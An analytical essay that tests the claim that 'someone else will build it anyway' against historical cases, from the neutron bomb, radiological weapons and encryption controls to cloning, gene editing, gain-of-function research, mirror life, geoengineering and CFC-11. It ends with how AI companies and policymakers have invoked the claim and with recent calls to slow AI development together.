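A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as neutrons and less as blast and heat. Neutrons pass through armour, so NATO planners hoped to use the weapon against Soviet tank crews in West Germany with less damage to nearby towns. When the American plans became public in 1977, critics attacked the neutron bomb as a weapon that killed people and spared property.

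President Carter put off production of the neutron bomb on 7 April 1978. He said his final decision would depend partly on whether the Soviet Union showed restraint in its own weapons programmes and deployments. He left the option open by ordering new warheads that could take the neutron components later.

The Soviet Union did not reduce its forces in return. Its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told visiting American senators that November that his country had tested a neutron bomb but never put it into production. That is weak evidence of restraint, because the weapon was mainly for stopping tanks and the Soviet side, which had far more tanks than NATO, had much less use for it.

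France announced in 1980 that it had tested a neutron bomb, and China tested one in 1988. China had begun its research in 1977, so Carter's decision can't have prompted it. China also had more reason than the Soviets to want the weapon, because it feared an invasion by Soviet tanks. Neither France nor China is known to have deployed it.

The United States eventually built more neutron bombs than any other country is known to have built. In August 1981 President Reagan ordered the military to assemble the weapons, and the country made roughly 700 for short-range missiles and artillery. It kept them on its own territory and retired them in the early 1990s. In the 1970s it had also briefly fitted similar warheads to interceptors at its only missile defence site.

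Carter's deferral of neutron bomb production lasted just over three years. It ended because a new president disagreed with him, and no rival had gained an advantage from it. The CNAS table lists the neutron bomb as a clear success of tacit restraint between the superpowers. That is fair if restraint means not using the weapon and not stationing it in Europe, where allied governments and the public objected, but it is wrong about production.

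### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Death Dust* (Meyer, Bidgood and Potter, 2020) compares the American and Soviet programmes, which both tested weapons and then ended without a treaty. A book of the same name by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues also covers Britain, Egypt and Iraq.

American interest in radiological weapons was as old as the atomic bomb project. In May 1941 a committee of scientists listed three military uses of nuclear fission, and the first was dropping radioactive material on enemy territory from aircraft. The armed forces tested radiological munitions at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah from 1949 to 1952, according to the DoD's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records*.

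The weapon was awkward to produce and store. To keep an enemy out of an area, the material had to emit strong gamma rays and have a half-life of between several weeks and about a year. If it decayed faster, it would be gone before anyone could use it. The Americans chose tantalum-182, which has a half-life of about 115 days, so about 11 per cent would be left after a year. A stockpile would have needed constant replacement, but the reactors that could make tantalum-182 were busy making plutonium for atomic bombs. In Kaplan's interview about the article, Meyer, Bidgood and Potter add that the American programme never had supporters as senior as the Soviet one did.

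The Soviet Union began its own radiological weapons programme in 1947, partly because it had information about the American one, and continued for about ten years. American intelligence didn't know about it, so supporters of radiological weapons in Washington couldn't use a Soviet threat to win funding, and the weapons lost out to chemical and nuclear ones. If they had known about the Soviet programme, they might well have kept their own. Poor intelligence had the opposite effect during the Second World War, when it encouraged the United States to build an atomic bomb against Germany, which was hardly trying to build one.

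The Soviet programme then ended too. Potter and colleagues list the American wind-down as one of several causes. By 1958 the Soviet programme's senior supporters had gone, and chemical and nuclear weapons were competing for the same resources. Concerns about health and safety mattered less. It isn't possible to tell how much the American exit contributed, but it seems to have removed part of the reason for the programme.

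The two governments proposed a treaty against radiological weapons in Geneva in 1979, more than twenty years after they had stopped working on them. The European Leadership Network attributes the treaty's failure partly to disputes over scope and definitions and partly to other countries treating the subject as a low priority. Britain had lost interest in the weapons by about 1952. Iraq tested three prototypes in the 1980s and also gave up. No country is known to have deployed a radiological weapon.

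These governments stopped because they had better ways to kill people, as the superpowers' enormous chemical and nuclear arsenals showed, not because they thought the weapon was too cruel. The idea may be returning in a different form. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and reports suggest that its warhead would have a cobalt casing to increase radioactive contamination. It doesn't meet the usual definition of a radiological weapon because it would use a nuclear explosion.

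### Strong encryption

The United States kept developing strong encryption but tried to stop it from spreading abroad, where the National Security Agency wanted to keep reading people's messages. The government classed strong encryption products as munitions, and for much of the 1990s companies could freely export most software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher with access to a network of computers searched enough 40-bit keys in eight days to decrypt a message that Netscape's export software had encrypted. Searching every 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as long as searching every 40-bit key.

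Officials knew they could not hold back strong encryption for ever. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the two main purposes of the controls were to delay its spread and to give the government influence over what companies developed, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less.

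Foreign companies sold encryption while the United States restricted its export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a George Washington University survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), found 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States. An earlier version of the survey had found 656 in December 1997, when there were 963 American products. The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and it soon had half the European market.

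The survey's total overstates foreign competition, because the survey identified only 167 of the products, about a fifth, as using one of the strong ciphers on its list. Many of the others used an older American standard with a 56-bit key, which a determined attacker could by then break. The total also doesn't show how many people used the products. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research, though its basic finding, that many foreign products existed, is easy to believe.

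*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) says the 1999 survey showed that the controls "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world. The 1999 survey couldn't have shown that, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes more cautiously that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users could still get it, and that these were probably the people the government worried about most.

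Encryption software was very easy to copy. A government had no practical way to keep a published algorithm inside its borders, though it can watch a reactor or a missile factory. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it was soon available abroad. Its early versions used a cipher developed in Switzerland. His supporters later exported the code of a newer version as a printed book, which the export rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back in.

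The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says its findings arguably helped change the policy. The controls may have given the intelligence agencies some extra years, but American companies lost business and some American products became less secure. Software designers had added weak "export-grade" options to common standards, and researchers were still finding security flaws caused by those options decades later. This case most clearly supports the claim that someone else will build it anyway, because people with a strong reason to want the technology could copy or write it themselves at little cost.

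### Usefulness, copying and what a cancellation reveals

How useful each technology was explains most of the differences between these cases. Banks and online sellers needed encryption. Nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological weapons had better substitutes. Governments seldom give up something valuable on their own, so these cases, like those in the larger collections, make restraint look easier than it is.

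The cost of copying matters most when a technology is useful. A small company could write encryption software, but only a few governments could build a nuclear reactor light enough for an aircraft. High costs don't always stop a rival, though. Britain and France had each committed to Concorde and spent heavily on it before the Americans gave up on their own supersonic airliner.

A cancellation can also change a rival's mind about whether a technology is worth having. Suppose that a rival gives a weapon an even chance of being useful. It thinks the leader would cancel a useless weapon 80 per cent of the time and a useful one 20 per cent of the time. When the leader cancels, the rival should lower the chance that the weapon is useful to

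(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20 per cent.

If the leader often gives in to public protest and would cancel even a useful weapon 60 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 43 per cent, so the rival has learned much less. Carter cancelled the neutron bomb under political pressure, after his own military had spent months explaining why it wanted the weapon. French and Chinese planners had little reason to conclude that it wouldn't work. The Soviet radiological programme faded after the American one had lost out to better weapons, which was a more informative reason to stop.

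The rival also has to believe that the program has been cancelled. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, some Soviet scientists did not believe it. The encryption controls, by contrast, showed foreign customers that the American government considered strong encryption valuable enough to restrict, and foreign companies used the restrictions in their advertising to persuade customers not to buy American.

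## Moratoria and bans in biology, climate research and industry

When one biologist, climate researcher or chemical manufacturer gives up a line of work, other laboratories or firms can often do it instead, as with encryption. The cases below therefore test the replacement claim as well as the rival claim.

| What people tried to stop | Who went on | How others found out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
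| Some recombinant DNA experiments (1974) | Almost everyone, once there were rules | They published | Built late |
| Human reproductive cloning (from 1997) | Nobody who could prove it | No proof to find | Never built |
| Babies with edited genomes (2015) | He Jiankui, in China | A journalist found his trial registration | Built in secret |
| Research that makes viruses more dangerous (2014–17) | Laboratories in China and the United States | They published | Built without delay |
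| Mirror-image bacteria (2024) | Nobody known | Nothing to find yet | Never built, and not yet possible |
| Outdoor solar geoengineering (Harvard, 2021–24) | Start-ups and a British agency | They announced it | Small releases without delay; never built on a scale that cools the planet |
| CFC-11, a chemical that destroys ozone (2010) | Factories, many of them in eastern China | Air samples | Built in secret |

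### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and he put off the experiment.

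In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait.

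The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, turned these ideas into rules for its grantees in June 1976. Its scientists also tested the original fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH loosened the rules from 1979, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt.

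The voluntary research pause associated with Asilomar lasted only seven months, and its organisers always meant to resume work. Even the tumour virus experiments were delayed by only about five years. Asilomar is therefore a weak example of scientists giving up dangerous research, although people often cite it as one.

The pause counts against the replacement claim in the short run. The field was fiercely competitive, yet no laboratory is known to have broken the pause while it lasted. It helped that few laboratories had the necessary materials. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had developed one of the most useful carriers for moving genes into bacteria, would send it to other scientists only if they promised not to use it for the risky experiments. Waiting also put scientists at little disadvantage, since their competitors were waiting too and everyone expected to resume soon.

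Commercial competition put more strain on the later rules. In 1977 a University of California, San Francisco, team trying to clone the insulin gene used a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only when the journal *Science* reported it that September. A year later Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his team to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because the rules for human DNA required the highest level of containment. The start-up Genentech beat him to human insulin by using a gene that chemists had built from scratch, which was subject to looser rules. The rules affected who won the race but hardly delayed the product, which American regulators approved in 1982.

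Vermeer argues that lasting agreement on norms matters in governing any technology, and that effective controls mostly apply to physical things. In 1974, biologists had both agreement and a physical control, because they shared a worry and depended on a few colleagues for materials. They could later buy the same materials from a catalogue, so those colleagues no longer controlled the supply.

### Human cloning

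Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Scientists removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from an adult sheep's udder and implanted the resulting embryo in another sheep. They made 277 fused eggs to get one lamb.

Dozens of countries banned cloning to make babies. The United States never passed a federal ban, though some states did, and the Food and Drug Administration says anyone who wanted to try would need its permission. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005, but only 84 countries voted for it.

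Several people said they would clone humans anyway. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl. It promised DNA tests but never provided them. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, also claimed to be cloning people but never produced a child whom others could examine. A DNA comparison would have proved any of these claims, and the people making them wanted publicity, so it seems unlikely that any of them succeeded, although nobody can rule out a secret birth.

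The absence of cloned people could be the result of restraint or simply of a bad technique. Monkeys are the best guide to how well cloning would work in people. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported cloning two macaques from the cells of a fetus, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 females. At that rate, a person would need about 90 embryos for a 90 per cent chance of one live birth, and more than twenty women to carry them. Copying a living adult would have been harder. The same team implanted 181 embryos made from adult cells in 42 females, and the two infants born soon died.

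There was also little reason to accept those odds, since infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm. By contrast, companies clone pet dogs for about $50,000, because some owners want it, the law allows it and nobody is much troubled by failed pregnancies in the surrogate dogs. Researchers also continued to clone human embryos where it had a scientific use. In 2013 a team in Oregon did so to make stem cells, without trying to start a pregnancy.

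The cloning bans probably stopped some clinics from experimenting on desperate patients. But cloning fails most of the time and few people want it, so it is a weak test of whether somebody will always step in. It would be a much better test if it became as reliable as ordinary fertility treatment.

### Babies with edited genomes

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so any resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a cheap and accurate editing method, made this practical in the 2010s. In 2015 scientists published several appeals for caution, and a Chinese team reported the first edits to human embryos, which could not have developed into babies. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium on heritable editing and said that other editing should go ahead only "without enacting modifications for descendants", according to UN News (2015). In December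 an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to use edited embryos for a pregnancy until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018. He had little medical reason for the experiment, because fertility clinics can already wash sperm to prevent the father from passing on HIV. The edits also didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from the virus.

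The public found out on 25 November 2018, when Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* published an article based on documents in a Chinese clinical trial register. He Jiankui, who had planned his own publicity campaign, quickly released videos about the twins. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy and had not made them public. Some said they had urged him to stop, but the norm against such work could not stop him while the people who knew kept quiet.

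He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. By then a third edited child had been born, from a pregnancy that began before he announced the first two births.

Scientists strengthened the norm elsewhere too. In March 2019, researchers from seven countries, including two inventors of CRISPR methods, called for a global moratorium. That June, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, first to prevent HIV infection and later deafness. Russia's health ministry said this would be premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. A 2020 survey of 106 countries found that 75 prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed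 such pregnancies.

Hundreds of laboratories could probably have edited an embryo by 2018, and only one had to do so to break the norm, as in the earlier calculation with many actors. This supports the claim that someone will eventually do it. The replacement claim has less support, because nobody is known to have taken He Jiankui's place after China stopped him. By the end of 2019, scientists tempted to follow him could see that he had been sentenced to prison and had won very little admiration.

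In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million from investors including the heads of OpenAI and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Both companies said they would begin with laboratory research. US law bars the country's drug regulator from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos, so an American company that wanted to do this would need the law to change or would have to work in a more permissive country. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Preventive had looked at the United Arab Emirates.

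In May 2025, before either company had announced its plans, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members develop treatments that change only the patient, and they would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against all gene editing. This commercial interest in restraint may make their support last longer. The companies are betting that parents will want edited children even though most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one.

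### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities. The controversial part makes dangerous microbes deadlier or easier to catch, so that scientists can learn which natural strains to watch for. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

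In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but they didn't resume it for a year. In spring 2013 a team in Harbin, China, reported that it had made 127 hybrids of bird flu and human flu, some of which spread between guinea pigs.

In October 2014, the American government paused funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible by air. The pause came after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and had found forgotten vials of smallpox. It interrupted about twenty projects, and NIH let around half of them continue after further review. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review for the riskiest proposals.

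Work on hybrid viruses continued during the pause. In 2015 a team led from North Carolina reported a SARS virus carrying the surface protein of a bat virus. The experiments had begun before the pause, and NIH allowed the team to finish them. In 2017 the Wuhan Institute of Virology described several hybrids of bat coronaviruses, made partly with American funding. NIH had decided that these experiments fell outside the pause because nobody expected the hybrids to be more dangerous to people. The pause's narrow definition explains the continued work at least as much as foreign competition does.

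The COVID-19 pandemic and the unresolved argument over whether it began with a laboratory accident made American policy much stricter. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and write a permanent policy. In June, NIH gave grant holders less than two weeks to report projects that might be covered, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September 2026 that the agency had suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that they remained suspended.

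The U.S. Government published the new rules in July 2026 in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They forbid federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven results and could seriously harm society. These results include making a microbe more harmful or more transmissible, helping it to evade immunity or drugs, and bringing back an extinct one. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, says the rules forbid experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. An independent board will review borderline proposals. A scientist who fails to recognise and report a forbidden result can lose federal funding for up to five years.

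These penalties work only on people who want American grants. The government says it would need new legislation to stop privately funded research. Universities that receive federal money must report dangerous research funded by others, so officials see some private work, but a company with no federal grants need only consider the government's advice. The policy also ends federal funding for research in "countries of concern". Laboratories there can continue with other money, and the government can no longer impose safety conditions through its grants.

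Scientists disagree about whether the rules restrict the right research. Huxiu quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, as saying that the rules could prove too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks they are meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Some experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

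Gain-of-function research supports the replacement claim better than cloning does. Many laboratories have the skills, the results can make a scientist famous, and a laboratory in another country loses nothing when an American grant ends. The work is also hard to detect. Outsiders learned about the experiments described here because scientists wanted to publish them, and a laboratory that didn't publish could do the same work unnoticed unless a virus escaped.

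### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite versions, and a mirror bacterium would be a cell made entirely of them. Enzymes and immune systems recognise molecules by shape, so they might not recognise such a cell. It could infect people, animals and plants, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria would struggle to attack it.

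In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in *Science* and published a 299-page technical report. They recommended "that research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted", as quoted by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering. Chemistry World reported that they thought a viable mirror microbe was at least ten years away. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out that some researchers had already been working towards a mirror microbe because they thought it would be harmless, and that many of them signed the warning after discussing the risks.

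The response to mirror life has been quick compared with the other cases. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for attempts to create it, and that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers recommended a global forum to work out rules, and UNESCO's bioethics committee joined calls for a global moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The American policy of July 2026 treats making mirror organisms as forbidden gain-of-function research. Scientists and officials met in Singapore in late September to discuss what to do next. But there is no binding international ban, and most of the restrictions don't cover private money.

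This is not yet good evidence that the restraint will last, because nobody is close to being able to build a mirror bacterium. The scientists have also given up little, since mirror life has hardly any benefit apart from the achievement of making it, according to the Straits Times article. Still, some signatories abandoned a goal of their own, and they did so earlier than scientists in any of the other cases here.

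The ban may become harder to keep as the surrounding science improves. Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because enzymes can't easily break them down, so they last longer in the body. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, which they called SpudCell, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It was neither alive nor a mirror cell, but someone who combined such work with advances in mirror molecules might one day need little extra effort to make a mirror bacterium. This is one way Bostrom's completion conjecture could come true.

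Scientists disagree about how early to stop work toward mirror cells. Waiting until someone is assembling one may be too late, but a ban on making large mirror proteins would block useful drugs. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, then regulating the key technologies. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a workshop that considered rules for particular steps toward a mirror cell.

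RAND researchers think some scientists may try to create mirror life despite the warnings, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They note that some laboratories have described a mirror cell as their goal, and they want the United States to start by working with China. They think a rival's mirror bacterium would be no more dangerous than one's own, because either could spread everywhere. So restraint depends on both sides recognising the danger, as in the earlier game where neither side wants the weapon.

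### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth the way a large volcanic eruption does, by putting sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight. For decades, climate scientists mostly avoided the subject, partly because they feared that a technical fix would weaken the case for cutting emissions. AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking this taboo, and reports that the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. So a few respected scientists had helped keep the field small until one of them opened it up.

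Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. A Harvard team wanted to release less than two kilograms of material, such as powdered chalk, from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 it planned a flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected, and the team's advisory committee recommended a delay. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. AI Impacts notes that the argument in such disputes is circular, because opponents object that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but nobody can show that without research.

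In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets had already launched balloons from Mexico containing small amounts of sulphur dioxide. It sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, and the company moved its launches to the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from it in April 2025. Later that year, Florida made it a crime to release substances to alter the weather or sunlight, punishable by up to five years in prison.

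Make Sunsets releases tiny amounts of sulphur dioxide. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 15 million tonnes of the gas into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by roughly half a degree for about a year. At one kilogram per balloon, Make Sunsets would need about 15 billion balloons to match that amount.

A company called Stardust has more serious plans. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, and it has raised $75 million, including a $60 million round led by the American investment firm Lowercarbon Capital, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It is developing its own reflective particles and systems to release them from aircraft and monitor them, and hopes to sell these together to governments. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that in March 2026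 the company was planning its first outdoor tests for as early as April. Douglas MacMartin, who studies geoengineering at Cornell University, thinks Stardust is moving much too fast.

Few laws restrict geoengineering. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2010 to avoid large-scale geoengineering, but they exempted small studies, and the United States never joined the convention. Governments have also started to fund research. In 2025 a British agency committed about £57 million to projects on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

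The replacement claim was largely right about small experiments. Harvard's team gave up an experiment that would have used a few kilograms of chalk, had an advisory committee and published its results. Start-ups with less public oversight took up the subject, as Maas's pessimists would expect. But Make Sunsets and Stardust both began before Harvard formally gave up the experiment, so it isn't clear that Harvard's decision affected them.

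Nobody has tried to cool the planet, although AI Impacts thinks it could be worth trillions of dollars a year. The particles used for cooling would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so somebody would have to keep a fleet of high-flying aircraft in the air for decades, in view of every other government, whereas He Jiankui needed to succeed only once, and in secret. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

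Powerful governments may be a greater risk than rogue ones. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly see geoengineering as a way to gain a strategic edge, while the rules lag behind. In November 2026, researchers, advocates and funders held a closed-door meeting on geoengineering in Iceland (Heatmap News, 2026, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*). Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, hopes governments will agree on international rules within a few years, modelled on the treaty that saved the ozone layer (Hendrik, 2026, *Un startup israeliano-american spune că a creat o particulă*).

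### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other countries kept making them and manufacturers found new uses for the chemicals. World production fell for a few years and then rose again. Up to that point, the claim that others would carry on anyway was right.

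In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. They soon tightened it to a complete phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and by 2010 for the rest. Every country eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol changed what each competitor stood to gain. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years. It could make substitutes, but they cost more, so nobody would buy them while rivals sold CFCs. Once the treaty bound its rivals too, DuPont could earn money from the substitutes. Members also agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would lose customers instead of winning them. Rich countries set up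 a fund that has paid poorer ones billions of dollars to switch.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

Factories used one of these chemicals, CFC-11, mainly to make foam. Production should have stopped almost everywhere by 2010, though old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas for decades.

Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of CFC-11 from measurements of ordinary air. If B is the amount in the atmosphere, E the amount emitted each year and τ the average time that the gas survives, then

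E = dB/dt + B/τ.

CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the air, so without new emissions the amount there would have fallen by about 1.9 per cent a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by slightly less than 0.9 per cent a year because leaks were still adding to it. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, after 2012, an increase of 25 per cent. Leaks from old products should shrink over time, so the rise suggested that someone was making the gas again. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown. Air takes about a year to mix between them, so the source was probably in the north. Measurements in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

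Monitoring stations on islands off South Korea and Japan recorded sudden peaks of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and an international team used weather models to trace this air to its origin. They concluded in 2019 that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before 2013, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was around half of the global increase. The rest could have come from anywhere that lacked a suitable station, including other parts of China.

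In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam than the legal alternatives. China inspected foam manufacturers, closed illegal production sites and increased its monitoring. Global CFC-11 emissions fell from an average of about 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–18 to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, when emissions from eastern China were back to their level before 2013.

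The cheating lasted about six years, but it was small. CFC-11 emissions peaked at roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, and the extra 13,000 tonnes was less than 4 per cent of that. A few firms did start making what others had given up, which is consistent with the replacement claim, but they could not replace the whole industry. They had to sell in secret, and their own government had no strong reason to protect them once other countries knew.

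This case also tests Vaynman and Volpe's theory that limits on technologies are hard to verify when the technologies are widely used and look like ordinary industry. A foam factory that uses CFC-11 looks much like one that doesn't, and inspectors could not have watched every factory in the world. But the ban was verifiable because CFC-11 escaped into the air, where any country could measure it without asking for access to the factories. The theory may still hold for things that leave no such trace, such as an altered virus stored in a freezer.

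## The claim as applied to AI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about artificial intelligence. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, someone other than Google should do it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

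Altman used the claim that someone would eventually build AI anyway as a reason to start competing. Google kept developing AI and hurried to release its own chatbot after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic by then, and Musk started xAI in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that Musk has indicated he takes part because the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would go on without him. AI now has more developers than it had in 2015, partly because people acted on the belief that others would build it.

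The claim reached the US Senate in 2023, when a subcommittee began a series of six hearings on AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that industry witnesses often presented AI as unavoidable and that senators repeated the idea. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, used the same image and explained that anyone could read the algorithms and send the software across the world. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of a pause that experts had called for, "I don't think it's going to happen."

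Leach points out a contradiction in the testimony, where witnesses described AI as both inevitable and so fragile that heavy regulation could stall it. Both can be true if American rules would only move development to China, but that is the rival claim, and it needs evidence about China. Leach is openly critical of the industry and gives representative quotations instead of counts. The study therefore shows that the claim circulated in the Senate, but not how much it influenced legislation.

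Anthropic has made the claim about rivals part of its policy. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under such a rule, a company in a close race would almost never pause.

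President Trump objects to a slowdown for a different reason. In November 2026, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good". Someone who believes that has little reason to stop even if every rival stops.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could learn to control it. They accepted that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for everyone to slow down together.

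Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slower pace in an essay on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed the idea within nine hours. The companies still had good reason to monitor one another, and their public statements did not commit any of them to a particular speed.

The proposals became more specific on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January. After training any model that advanced the field, the company would also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit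 on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved.

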